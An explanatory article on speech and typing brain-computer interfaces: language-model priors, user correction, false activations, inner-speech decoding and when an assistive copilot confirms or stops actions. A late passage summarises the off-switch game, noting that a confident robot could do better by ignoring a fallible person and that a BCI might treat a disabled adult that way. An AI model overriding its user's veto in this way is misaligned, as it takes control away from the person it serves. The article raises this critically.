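A speech BCI may have to choose among more than a hundred thousand words, many of which sound alike, whereas a copilot for a robotic arm chooses among the few objects on a table. To narrow the choice, the speech BCI uses a language model, which estimates how likely each word is given the words around it. These estimates act as the prior. As in the example of the two cups, they help on average but make errors more likely when the user wants to say something unusual. Some newer systems also use a large language model to write phrases or whole replies for the user to pick from.

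### From brain activity to speech sounds

Casey Harrell, the man with ALS who speaks through a BrainGate implant, uses a system that first estimates speech sounds and then looks for words that fit them. According to Card and colleagues, his electrodes supply the decoder with 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses the recent numbers to assign probabilities to 41 options: the 39 phonemes, or speech sounds, of American English, plus silence and a "blank" that means no new sound. The network decodes speech that he attempts with his facial muscles, and whether such a decoder could also pick up words that someone only thinks is a separate problem.

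At Harrell's average speed, a word takes just over a second, so the network produces about 13 sets of probabilities per word. Most words have far fewer phonemes than that. The software merges repeats and drops the blanks, so a run such as "k, k, blank, oh, oh, t" becomes "k-oh-t", or "coat".

The blank also makes training easier. Harrell's speech is severely impaired, so it would be hard to mark when he attempted each sound. The training method, connectionist temporal classification, needs only the correct sequence of phonemes, which the software looks up in a pronouncing dictionary. The method then adds up the probabilities of all the timings that would produce that sequence.

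### From sounds to words

In an article for Discover Magazine, the researchers put the accuracy of the decoded phonemes at over 90%. At 90%, a 30-phoneme sentence would contain about three errors, so the software searches for the sentence that best fits both the sounds and ordinary English, rather than looking up each string of sounds in a dictionary.

The search builds several candidate sentences at once, extends each with possible next words and discards the least promising. To judge the words, it uses an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of a word from the few words before it. The one in the Discover article looks at the previous four and learned from millions of sentences. Systems of this kind typically give each candidate sentence $W$ a score such as

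$$\text{score}(W) = \log P_{\text{neural}}(W \mid x) + \lambda \log P_{\text{LM}}(W)$$

Here $P_{\text{neural}}$ is the probability of the sentence's phonemes given the neural activity $x$, $P_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's probability for the sentence, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the language model.

Suppose a user tries to say "My son wants a new goat". "Goat" and "coat" differ only in their first sound. The network gives "g" a probability of 0.6 and "k" 0.4, so the neural evidence favours the right word. But after "son wants a new", the language model gives "coat" a probability of 0.02 and "goat" only 0.001. If everything else is equal and $\lambda$ is 1, the parts of the score that differ are

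$$\text{goat: } \log 0.6 + \log 0.001 = -0.51 - 6.91 = -7.42$$

$$\text{coat: } \log 0.4 + \log 0.02 = -0.92 - 3.91 = -4.83$$

The higher score wins, so the screen shows "My son wants a new coat". For "goat" to win, the network would have to give "g" a probability above 95%. Halving $\lambda$ lowers that threshold to about 82% but also makes the system worse at correcting uncertain sounds when the user is saying something ordinary.

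Harrell sees words appear as he speaks. When he finishes, the software runs the search again with a fuller n-gram model, and a large language model rescores the best candidates. This takes a median of 1.8 seconds, or 5.2 seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. The large model can use context that an n-gram model misses. In a sentence such as "My son keeps animals and he wants a new goat", the words "keeps animals" hint at a farm, but the four words just before "goat" do not. However, the large model can only choose among the candidates the search has kept.

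The vocabulary is another limit. Harrell's system has more than 125,000 words, but the search has to replace any name outside that list with other words, however clear the brain signal is. For names and passwords, he can spell letter by letter or use an on-screen keyboard.

### Why fluent errors are hard to spot

The errors that remain after a language model selects a sentence tend to be ones that a listener would accept. A listener who doesn't know what the speaker meant can only check whether the words exist, the grammar works and the sentence makes sense, and the model selects sentences on much the same grounds. If the screen shows "My son wumps a new goat", the listener can see that "wumps" is wrong and ask about it. If it shows "My son wants a new coat" when the speaker meant something else, the listener has no reason to ask.

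A synthetic voice can remove another clue that a word may be wrong, since it normally pronounces doubtful words as smoothly as certain ones. Harrell's voice software imitates how he sounded before ALS.

One of his decoded sentences was "thank you and i will have this later". He marked it as having one wrong word, but nothing in the sentence shows which. Card and colleagues didn't test how often listeners noticed such mistakes.

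The number of wrong words also doesn't show how much an error matters. "I can take this medicine" and "I can't take this medicine" have opposite meanings, but they differ by only one phoneme and one word, and both are good English.

### Nearly two years of use at home

Harrell was 45 when he joined the trial in 2023. He could still move his eyes and, to some extent, his neck. He could communicate at 6.8 words a minute with an expert interpreter and at 6.3 with a mouse controlled by head movements. He has averaged 56 words a minute with the implant.

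Card and colleagues followed him for 22 months after surgery. He communicated 183,060 sentences, almost two million words, and ran the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, including some idle time. He averaged 3.7 hours a day for the first nine months, when a researcher had to be present, and 9.5 hours a day once his care partners could connect the equipment themselves. They set it up in about 20 minutes each day, and he can then use it for up to 19 hours without their help. He talks with family and friends, writes emails and has kept a full-time job.

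The best-known result is a word accuracy of more than 99%. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, puts it in the headline and explains in the subheading that it comes from controlled tests. In these tests, Harrell attempted to say sentences that the researchers displayed on a screen. When he chose his own words, he rated each sentence himself:

| Harrell's rating in free use | Share of sentences |
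| --- | --- |
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Wrong at first, but he corrected it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

Part of the gap arises because one result measures correct words and the other measures entirely correct sentences. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If 99% of the words were right and errors fell at random, about 90% of such sentences would be entirely correct. By the same rough calculation, getting 53.3% of sentences entirely correct corresponds to a word accuracy of about 94%.

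His way of speaking probably accounts for more of it. The 99% comes from tests in which he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. At home he later mouthed the words silently. When the researchers tested silent speech, he averaged about 50 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy. At that rate, about 68% of 11-word sentences would be entirely correct. Card and colleagues also found that accuracy varied with fatigue, topic and sentence length, and that Harrell often ran several sentences together, which gave each "sentence" more chances to contain a mistake. His results improved over the study, but they acknowledge that free conversation was still less accurate than the tests.

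According to the paper's summary, he labelled 92% of sentences at least mostly correct, including those he repaired. Most repairs were small. He changed about 13% of the words in the repaired sentences, or one or two per sentence.

The ratings also vary in strictness. He rated a sentence correct only if it was exactly what he had tried to say, so even "cat" in place of "cats" disqualified it. For "mostly correct", he required only about two thirds of the words to be right. One such sentence was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales".

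Even so, the implant clearly helps Harrell. He communicates about eight times as fast with it as he did with an interpreter, and he chose it over his other options. It is unclear how many other people would get similar results, since the study had only one participant.

### Rating and correcting a sentence

*A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes the screens that Harrell uses. When he stops speaking, he selects "Done" or waits six seconds. The next screen shows the sentence with four buttons labeled "Correct", "One word wrong", "Mostly correct" and "Incorrect". The people around him also learn from his choice how far to trust the sentence. He can then have the synthetic voice read it out or send it to his computer as typed text.

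He presses these buttons by looking at them for half a second to a second. The software draws his gaze towards the centre of a nearby button, which makes it easier to select. Card and colleagues compared gaze with the neural cursor on grids of two sizes. With tiles about 1.8 inches wide, gaze was faster, at 2.6 bits per second compared with 1.7 for the neural cursor. With tiles less than half as wide, gaze reached only 0.8, while the neural cursor reached 2.9. Harrell therefore uses gaze for the BCI's large buttons and the neural cursor for the small ones on his own computer.

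If a sentence is wrong, he can open a correction screen, which first shows other complete sentences from the language-model search. If none is right, he can select a word and see alternatives from a second language model, add or delete words, or type on the on-screen keyboard. In one demonstration, he corrected "Hello how did you" to "Hello how are you".

The design went through three versions after Harrell found it impractical to repeat a whole sentence because of one wrong word. The time he spent on corrections rose from 19 seconds per sentence in the first version to 62 in the third, while the share of sentences he marked fully correct afterwards rose from 40% to 59%. Peracha and colleagues take this to mean he found the extra time worthwhile. But at his usual speed he could say nearly 60 words in 62 seconds, so in conversation it often makes sense to let a small mistake pass.

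Complete alternative sentences were quicker to use but accounted for only 9% of his successful corrections, and he made the rest word by word. Typing the replacement worked best, after which 76% of sentences were fully correct. This may be because language models are most likely to suggest common words, so when a user says something unusual, the alternatives may also be wrong.

The ratings also help train the decoder. After five or six new sentences, the software creates an adjustment for that day's signals and starts refining it in the background. About two thirds of the new sentences go into training, mixed with sentences from three earlier days. The software tests the updated decoder on the rest and keeps the update only if it improves the results. This guards against a bad update, but only if the test sentences have the right text. If Harrell accepted "coat" when he had meant "goat",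 that mistake could end up in either the training or the test sentences.

Free conversation has no known text to check against, so both the retraining and the accuracy figures depend on Harrell's judgment. He can read the screen, remember what he meant and press the right button, and he knew that careful ratings would improve the system. He told the researchers that he pressed the wrong button on less than 1% of sentences, but they could not verify this. The figures also leave out anything he said in privacy mode, when the system saves no data.

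The same software might produce equally fluent sentences for someone who couldn't read the screen or reliably select a rating, but researchers would have no comparable measure of how often those sentences were right. They could still measure accuracy on prompted text, but Harrell's results suggest that this would overstate accuracy in everyday use.

### Letters weighted by a language model

In a typing interface, the user picks letters. *Brown University's Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis (2026)* describes an implant that let two people, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, type on a standard keyboard layout by attempting finger movements.

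Typing with scalp electrodes is much slower. A common method, the P300 speller, shows a grid of letters and flashes its rows and columns in turn. The brain produces a signal called the P300 about 300 milliseconds after the letter the user is focusing on lights up. The computer uses the timing of this signal to work out the letter. Because the signal is weak, a speller usually needs several flashes per letter.

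A language model can make likely letters easier to select. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* reports simulations using EEG from 78 people. In these simulations, language models raised typing speed by up to about 45% when the classifier was trained on the user's own data, and by up to about 75% when it was trained on other people's. This fits Bayesian inference, in which a prior matters most when the evidence is weak.

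Gorenshtein and colleagues reanalysed 3,373 letter selections by 47 people with ALS to estimate how much of the output comes from the language model, according to Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026). They combined the EEG with 25 language models. On average, the language model accounted for 8.6% of the change in the letters' probabilities and the brain signals for 91.4%. In 4.4% of selections, the combination produced the right letter when the brain signals alone would have produced a wrong one.

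This is good evidence that letter-by-letter spelling depends mostly on the user's brain signals. However, the 4.4% includes only the selections that the language model corrected, not those where it replaced a right letter with a wrong one, which would matter to a user spelling an unusual name. The result also can't be applied to systems that propose whole sentences, because these users selected every letter.

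### Phrases and replies written by a language model

*ChatBCI (2024)* added suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to a P300 speller. The user could spell the first letters of a word and pick a completion, or pick a predicted next word without spelling anything. Seven people first copied a sentence they had composed and then improvised one using the suggestions. They saved about 53% of keystrokes when copying and 81% when improvising. Part of the difference may be because people improvising can change what they say to suit the suggestions. *MindChat (2025)* uses the newer GPT-4o in a similar way and can suggest complete sentences.

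In November 2026, engineers at Rutgers University announced ChatBCI-Assist, which they describe in *IEEE Transactions on Biomedical Engineering*. Its language model suggests words and phrases based on the conversation and what the user has selected so far. In an example from 张 (2026), *无需逐字拼写*, a user who wants to say "I want water" can pick "Please pour me a glass of water". The user can also ignore the suggestions and keep spelling. The model runs on the user's own computer, so private messages don't have to go to a company's servers.

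Antipov (2026), in *Тело обречено молчать, разум ещё может говорить. ИИ бросает вызов параличу*, reports that the team trained the model further on examples of everyday communication by people with ALS. Volunteers averaged 19.7 characters a minute when reproducing a sentence exactly, nearly twice the speed of a speller with dictionary suggestions. When they could reword the sentence but had to keep its meaning, they averaged 30.7, nearly three times the speller's speed. If these speeds count the characters in the finished message, wordier suggestions would raise the measured speed without conveying more.

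At five characters to a word, 30.7 characters a minute is about six words a minute. That is roughly a ninth of Harrell's speed, but it doesn't require surgery. Peracha and colleagues cite other EEG spellers that reached 60 characters a minute with healthy users. The Rutgers team has also tested ChatBCI-Assist only on healthy people, and plans a trial with people who have ALS. Research on such systems is still sparse. One review, *Large Language Models Integrated into Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication and Control*, covered only nine studies.

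A chatbot can write still more of the message. Bradford Smith, a Neuralink participant with ALS, reportedly used one in 2025 to help him write replies. Synchron has a similar feature that suggests replies. The decoder in such a system only has to move a cursor or detect a click.

| Kind of system | What the user chooses | What the language model supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harrell's speech BCI | Every word, by attempting to say it | A choice among words that fit the decoded sounds |
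| P300 speller with weighted letters | Every letter | A push towards likely letters |
| ChatBCI-Assist | Some letters or words, then a suggested phrase | The wording of the phrase |
| Chatbot that drafts replies | A draft, perhaps after giving a short instruction | The wording, and possibly the opinion or facts in it |

Suggestions have an advantage over speech decoding because the user can read the phrase before choosing it. But a decoding error can do more damage than in a letter-by-letter speller, where one misread selection produces a wrong letter that looks like a typing mistake. If the options are complete sentences, the same error can produce a polite, grammatical request that the user never chose.

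Even when a phrase is selected correctly, it may not be what the user wanted to say. In an example from Antipov, a user who wants to write "I'm thirsty" gets the suggestion "Give me some water". Someone who wanted tea could reject it and spell out the request, but at about 20 characters a minute, many people would probably settle for water. With a drafted reply, the user may settle for an opinion that isn't quite theirs, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for the words.

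## Telling intended commands from private thought and rest

A decoder built to select a word or direction will select one even while its user is listening to the radio. Neurons keep firing at rest, and *Classifying motion states from neural activity of non-human primates for brain-computer interfaces* notes that decoders turn this activity into erratic cursor movements. Many BCIs therefore include a gate, a step that detects whether the user intends any output.

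A gate can miss a command or produce a false activation. It typically estimates the probability $p$ that the user intends something and opens when $p$ is above a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false activations, so the best setting depends on how bad each error is. If $C_F$ is the cost of a false activation and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, the gate should open when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

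If a false activation is nine times as bad as a miss, the gate should pass a command only when the probability that the person intended it is at least 90%, but that threshold should be 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false activation.

### Missed clicks and false clicks

Candrea, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface*, tested two thresholds for registering a click with a 61-year-old man with ALS. The software highlighted the rows and columns of a keyboard in turn, and he clicked by trying to close his hand. Ten times a second, a neural network labelled his brain activity "grasp" or "rest". At first, the software clicked only if the last seven labels were all "grasp", but later it required only four of the seven.

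| Median result | Seven of seven | Four of seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts detected | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| False clicks per hour | 1.74 | 6.03 |
| Delay before the click appeared | 0.93 s | 0.68 s |
| Correct characters per minute | 9.1 | 10.2 |

He preferred the looser setting, which makes sense for spelling, where a false click wastes a few seconds. With nine sessions per setting, the difference in false clicks could be due to chance, but the gains in speed were statistically significant.

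Retraining can also reduce missed attempts while increasing false clicks. When Candrea and colleagues simulated a detector that kept learning from recent spelling sessions, it caught 99.1% of attempts instead of 97.3%, but false clicks rose from about 9 to 38 an hour.

### What a small error rate means over a whole day

Six false clicks an hour are hardly noticeable while someone is spelling. At the looser setting, the system detected about 696 of the man's clicks an hour, so less than 1% of all clicks were false.

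Suppose someone leaves the same detector on for 24 hours and tries to click 200 times. It detects about 196 of the attempts and adds about 145 false clicks (6.03 per hour × 24 hours), so 43% of its clicks are unintended. The stricter setting gives about 42 false clicks and 190 real ones, so 18% are unintended. The detector is as accurate as before, but the user spends much more of the day not trying to click.

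*Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports that the woman in the Dutch study ran her BCI for 20 to 24 hours a day for almost a year, mainly to call her caregiver.

The calculation assumes that false clicks are as common at rest as during spelling, but at night they may be far more common. *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues, 2026) tested the Dutch woman's daytime detector on recordings from 17 nights when she wasn't using the BCI. The detector would have produced 245 false clicks an hour. A second detector, for a longer signal that could bring up the option to call a caregiver, would have gone off 13 times an hour. Both detectors had worked well during the day, but her brain signals were stronger and more variable at night.

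The team therefore built a night mode around a pattern unlikely to occur by accident. Her eyes were taped shut at night, so she used the rhythm of her ventilator as a cue. She tried to move her hand for one four-second breathing cycle, rested for the next, and repeated this for about a minute and a half. Each time she stopped trying, the low-frequency power in her motor cortex rose. After about 11 rises at the right intervals, the software let her call for help.

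Caregivers kept records for 337 nights, of which 79% had no errors, 8% had at least one false call and 15% had at least one missed call. To reduce missed calls, the researchers lowered the requirement from 11 rises to 10, but they went back to 11 after two false calls in one night. Although the woman needed help clearing her lungs, she cared more about avoiding false calls than missed ones, because she could repeat a missed call, whereas a false one woke her and her caregiver.

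The caregivers identified false calls by asking her whether she had meant to call. As her ability to communicate declined, they could no longer tell which calls were false, and she, her care team and the researchers eventually agreed to stop using the night mode.

### Listening and reading

Speech BCIs can also activate falsely when the user hears someone else talking, because parts of the motor cortex respond to heard speech. In *Don't put words in my mouth*, Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) recorded from the brain surface of five people being treated for epilepsy. They trained a decoder on recordings of the participants saying syllables such as "do", "re" and "mi", then ran it on recordings made while they watched and heard a woman say the same syllables. On average, the decoder classified 37% of the heard syllables as the listener's own speech (range 4% to 93%). Correcting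 for differences in resting activity between the recordings lowered the average to 21%.

These participants could speak normally, and the decoder learned from only about nine minutes of data, so the figures may not apply to BCI users. The problem also looks fixable, since a classifier trained on hearing, speaking and rest told them apart 92% of the time, compared with 68% by chance.

Silva, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, built such a gate at the University of California, San Francisco, and tested it live with two people who had lost their speech to strokes. One network ran continuously to detect possible attempts to speak. A second used about four seconds of brain activity around each possible attempt to estimate the probability that it was attempted speech rather than reading or listening. If the probability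 was above 65%, a third network chose among ten words.

Neither participant set off the system during a total of 63 minutes of reading articles or listening to podcasts. One of them also silently recalled memories for six minutes without a false activation. The system once mistook a laugh for speech. When the researchers reran the long recordings without the second network, and with a first network trained only on speech, false activations came as often as every 27 seconds for one participant and every three minutes for the other.

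This is good evidence that the gate helps, but 63 minutes is short compared with a day. Even with no false activations in that time, the true rate could plausibly be nearly three an hour, or about 45 in a 16-hour day.

Checking also takes time. This system already needed at least three seconds to identify the word, so the check added only about a tenth of a second, but it would delay a faster decoder more. In simulations, the check needed about one second of activity after the start of an attempt for one participant and two for the other. The first said he would always accept a delay of one or two seconds for fewer false activations. The second would accept it in situations such as a presentation at work, but in casual conversation she preferred a fast system that sometimes spoke by mistake.

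### Speech and gestures together

A system with two kinds of output must detect whether the user intends one, both or neither. The UCSF avatar, which can speak and gesture at once, uses two decoders in parallel. Each can recognise rest, so the avatar can do one without the other, as Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) explains in *Мозговой имплантат помог воспроизвести речь и жесты парализованных людей*.

The two decoders can interfere with each other because speech and gestures activate overlapping parts of the motor cortex. A decoder trained only on speech might mistake an attempted wave for a word. NIH reports that brain activity looked very different when participants attempted speech and gestures at once, so designers cannot simply add the two signals together. It also reports that the decoders did better after training on these combined attempts.

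One of the two people who controlled the avatar achieved 85% accuracy for gestures and 75% for speech. The other had a median accuracy of 100% for both over three blocks of a conversation task, according to *单个脑机接口装置同步解码言语与手势* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). The researchers want to test more people and larger sets of words and gestures. Accuracy in a short conversation doesn't show how often the avatar would move or speak over a day without the user intending it. False activations from the two decoders add up, so if each produced one an hour, the user would experience two an hour.

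### Inner speech in the motor cortex

Many people silently talk to themselves, and a speech BCI might pick that up too. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* with four BrainGate participants who had electrodes in the motor cortex. They were a 68-year-old woman with ALS, a 52-year-old woman who had had a stroke, a 33-year-old man with ALS who could move only his eyes, and Casey Harrell.

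The participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently. Imagining could mean picturing the mouth movements or hearing a voice in one's head. When the 68-year-old tried to speak aloud, a simple classifier identified the word 98% of the time. When she only imagined the movements, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. For the woman who had had a stroke, the classifier identified words she heard more accurately (92%) than words she tried to say (80%).

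Inner speech was much like a weaker version of attempted speech. Each word produced a similar pattern of activity in both cases, but the patterns for different words were closer together when the person only imagined them. This weaker activity may be why inner speech doesn't move the mouth. The strong similarity counts against another theory, that the brain keeps inner and attempted speech apart by using unrelated patterns.

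The team then decoded whole imagined sentences in real time. Participants saw a sentence and said it in their heads at their own pace. Harrell imagined a well-known actor's voice coming out of his mouth. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got 14% of words wrong for Harrell, 24% for the older woman and 33% for the younger one. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the error rate ranged from 26% to 54% over three sessions with Harrell and the younger woman, though each session had only 15 to 29 test sentences. In tests of attempted speech, Harrell's error rate is about 1%.

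Even so, all three people who used the inner-speech decoder preferred it to attempted speech because it took less effort and looked more natural.

A BCI designed for attempted speech may also pick up inner speech. Decoders trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on imagined sentences for all three participants. This is a low bar, because the output only had to match the right sentence better than it matched the others.

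### Counting and remembering

People who imagine a sentence on request are cooperating, so the team also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. The 68-year-old saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, and had to remember them before moving a joystick in those directions. Many people would repeat "up, right, up" to themselves. While she waited to move, her speech cortex contained information about all three arrows.

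This could have been preparation for the hand movement, so the researchers gave her two similar tasks that required less verbal memory. In one she had to remember a single arrow, and in the other she had to copy a drawing made of three lines. They could not decode the directions better than chance in either task. The signal was also stronger when they told her to memorise arrows in words than when they told her to memorise them as a picture. These comparisons make inner speech the most likely explanation. The effect was weaker in the woman who had had a stroke, and appeared only once she began to respond.

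Harrell and the same woman also counted shapes of a particular colour in a crowded grid. The decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted, as one would expect if they were saying "one, two, three" in their heads. For this analysis, the researchers used a language model that could output only numbers, so the evidence of counting is the upward trend, not the presence of numbers. The model was not biased towards rising numbers, and the trend was absent when participants imagined ordinary sentences. With the usual large vocabulary, the system produced an average of only 0.45 number words per trial for Harrell and 2.0 for the woman, although there were 10 to 20 shapes to count.

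Finally, Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about things such as a favourite film quote. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers did not publish the phrases, partly for privacy and partly because they didn't know whether the phrases reflected what the participants were thinking. That caution seems right, because a language model can produce a plausible phrase from noise. Better recordings might reveal more, but some thoughts may not take the form of words.

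### The motor-intent dimension

Inner speech resembles a weaker version of attempted speech, so a gate that relied on signal strength alone might confuse a faint attempt with a vivid thought. Kunz and colleagues also found that trying to speak shifts the average neural activity in a particular direction, largely regardless of the word. They call this second difference the motor-intent dimension.

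To find that direction, they averaged the activity over all seven words, once for attempted speech ($c_A$) and once for inner speech ($c_I$). The motor-intent dimension is the direction from one average to the other:

$$m = \frac{c_A - c_I}{\lVert c_A - c_I \rVert}$$

For example, suppose two electrodes have average readings of (8, 6) for attempted speech and (5, 2) for inner speech. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $m$ = (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each reading by the matching part of $m$ and adding the results gives attempted speech an average score of 9.6 and inner speech 4.6. A new reading of (7, 5) scores 8.2, which is closer to the average for attempted speech. The real calculation used 128 measurements from each array.

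When the researchers removed this dimension from the data, a classifier confused attempted and imagined versions of the same word more often but still identified the words about as well. The dimension therefore mainly reflects whether the person is trying to speak. It was also present in the man who could move only his eyes, whose attempts to speak produced no visible movement.

The team had to mix attempted and imagined words within the same block of trials, because signal drift between blocks could have created a false difference in average activity between them. Drift could presumably also cause a gate that relies on this dimension to misclassify inner speech as an attempt to speak.

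### Silencing inner speech or locking the decoder

The first safeguard the team tried is for BCIs that decode attempted speech. They trained the decoder to label attempted sentences with their sounds and imagined sentences as silence. On recorded data, the decoder produced almost nothing during inner speech and was about as accurate as before on attempted speech. The team has not tested this in live use, where the user would react to the output. The participants also imagined the sentences on cue, and spontaneous thoughts may produce different brain signals.

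That method doesn't help someone who wants to communicate through inner speech, so the team also tried a keyword that unlocks the decoder. The keyword was "chittychittybangbang", which has a distinctive series of sounds and rarely comes up by accident. The 68-year-old imagined 40 sentences twice, once with the keyword in front and once without. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%).

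With one participant and 80 trials, the true accuracy could be as low as 93%. The keyword also came before half the sentences in the test, and the researchers had set the language model to expect this. Someone who used the BCI all day would think many more sentences without the keyword than with it. If 500 private sentences a day each had a 1.25% chance of unlocking the decoder, about six would unlock it.

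The system also has to decode private speech, because it can only detect the keyword by decoding inner speech continuously. It suppresses the output until the keyword appears, so the user's privacy depends on what happens to the suppressed text, which is partly a matter for the law on neural data.

An attempted movement could avoid this problem. In *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, a paralysed man started spelling by silently attempting to speak and stopped by attempting to move his hand. The system distinguished the two signals with 98% accuracy. If an attempted hand movement also unlocked the decoder, the software wouldn't need to decode inner speech while locked, but the implant would have to cover the brain's hand area as well as its speech area.

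## Confirming, undoing and stopping an action

No gate blocks every unintended command, and a gate doesn't help when the user wants something but the system infers the wrong thing. The user therefore needs to be able to confirm an action before it starts, stop it midway or undo it afterwards. Intervening later interrupts fewer correct actions but gives wrong ones more time to do damage.

### Confirming before the action

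*NOIR 2.0* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm whose user accepts or rejects each decoded choice by tensing the jaw, which produces a strong electrical signal from the muscle. The user picks an object by looking at it on a screen for 10 seconds while the objects flicker at different rates. To pick an action, the user imagines moving a hand or the legs, or rests.

In a test with one healthy participant, the EEG decoder found the right object 88% of the time and the right action 61% of the time. The system read the jaw signal correctly every time. Tasks such as pouring tea took four to six actions. If errors were independent, a decoder with 61% accuracy would get five actions in a row right in only 8% of attempts. When a person can reject a wrong choice, the error leads to another try instead of spoiling the task. At 61% accuracy, each action would take an average of 1.6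 tries.

Choosing and checking each step is slow. The three tasks took an average of 8.3 minutes, including 4.8 minutes for the participant's decisions and the decoding. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o suggest the next object and action from a single earlier demonstration, and its suggestions were right 83% of the time. With this and a similar shortcut for positioning the arm, the time spent on decisions and decoding fell from 5.1 minutes to 3.2 for wiping up a spill but rose from 6.6 to 7.9 for pouring tea.

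Naming the goal in the question also helps the user catch a wrong guess. *MindEye-OmniAssist* (2025) describes an assistive robot that names the goal aloud and asks whether it is right. The user looks at the lower part of the scene to agree or the upper part to reject, and looking at the middle does nothing. If the robot only asked "Shall I start?", a user who wanted a cup could unknowingly approve a reach for a phone.

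The designer also has to choose what the system does when it gets no answer from the user. If a robot waits for confirmation before bringing water, a user whose signal has failed doesn't get her drink. If it goes ahead unless she objects, the same failure keeps her from stopping a wrong action. Waiting seems the better default for actions that are hard to reverse.

*NeuroCommitSSM* describes a way to avoid asking the user for confirmation. Its software computes a readiness score from EEG, muscle activity and eye tracking, and the robot moves only if the score stays high for long enough. On recorded data, the software wrongly detected readiness in 0.75 of every 1,000 windows of rest. Because a new window starts every quarter of a second, this would be about 11 false detections per hour of rest. Sustaining a signal takes less effort than answering a question, but it confirms only that the user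 wants to act, not that the robot has the right goal.

Confirmation can't fix errors that happen after the user says yes, such as a gripper slipping. It is also poorly suited to urgent actions, such as braking a wheelchair.

### When a copilot should ask first

Suppose a right action is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs 4, and answering a question costs 0.2 in time and effort. The copilot's confidence $p$ is the probability that it has inferred the right action. If it acts without asking, the average result is

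$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

If it asks and the answer is reliable, the user blocks every wrong action, so the average result is

$$p - 0.2$$

Acting is better when $5p - 4 > p - 0.2$, or $p > 0.95$. In general, a copilot should act without asking only when its confidence exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty for a mistake is 40, as it might be for spilling boiling water on someone, the threshold rises to 0.995. If the penalty is only 0.5 because the user can easily undo the mistake, the threshold falls to 0.6.

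Now suppose the system misreads the answer 10% of the time. It then cancels a tenth of the right actions and carries out a tenth of the wrong ones, so asking gives

$$0.9p - 0.1 \times 4(1-p) - 0.2 = 1.3p - 0.6$$

Acting is now better when $p$ exceeds about 0.92. The copilot can also do nothing, which is worth 0, and with less reliable answers this becomes the best choice more often:

| Answers misread | Do nothing if confidence is below | Ask if it is between | Act if it is above |
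| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.46 and 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.63 and 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.74 and 0.84 | 0.84 |

Once the system misreads more than 37.5% of answers, asking is never the best choice.

These thresholds only work if the copilot's confidence is accurate. A copilot that reports 96% confidence but is right 90% of the time will act without asking and average 0.5 per action, whereas asking reliably would have averaged 0.7. The copilot can be overconfident in this way if its set of possible goals leaves out what the user wants.

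*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the general form of the problem. A robot is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. If the person always allows good actions and blocks bad ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The basic model has no penalty for waiting, so even a very confident robot does at least as well by waiting.

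The result changes if the person makes mistakes, because a confident enough robot can then do better by ignoring that person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They add that this reasoning clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. But a BCI could treat such an adult like the toddler, because the copilot can't tell a sensible "no" that the decoder misread from a bad decision.

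Their model of human error also assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A decoder does not become more accurate as the stakes rise, so it may misread "no" as often when the cup holds boiling water as when it is empty. Giving the user a more reliable way to answer would be better than having the copilot ask less often.

### Stopping an action midway

A stop command adds no delay when the device is doing the right thing, but the user has to keep watching and react quickly enough when something goes wrong.

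In *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)*, Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues (2014) tested an eye-movement command for reopening a motorised hand exoskeleton. An EEG decoder closed the exoskeleton around the wearer's hand when they imagined grasping. The 12 healthy volunteers were asked to close it when they saw a green square and keep it still when they saw a red one. In one condition, they used EEG alone. In the other, they could also reopen the hand by looking fully to the left or right. Electrodes beside the eyes detected these movements through electrooculography (EOG).

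| Average result | EEG only | EEG with an eye-movement stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far the hand closed on green | 64% | 61% |
| How far the hand closed on red | 36% | 12% |
| Red trials in which it closed more than a quarter of the way | 46% | 10% |

The small difference on green was not statistically significant, so the stop made the device safer without noticeably weakening control. But the volunteers knew from the red square that any movement was a mistake, and at home they would have to notice this themselves.

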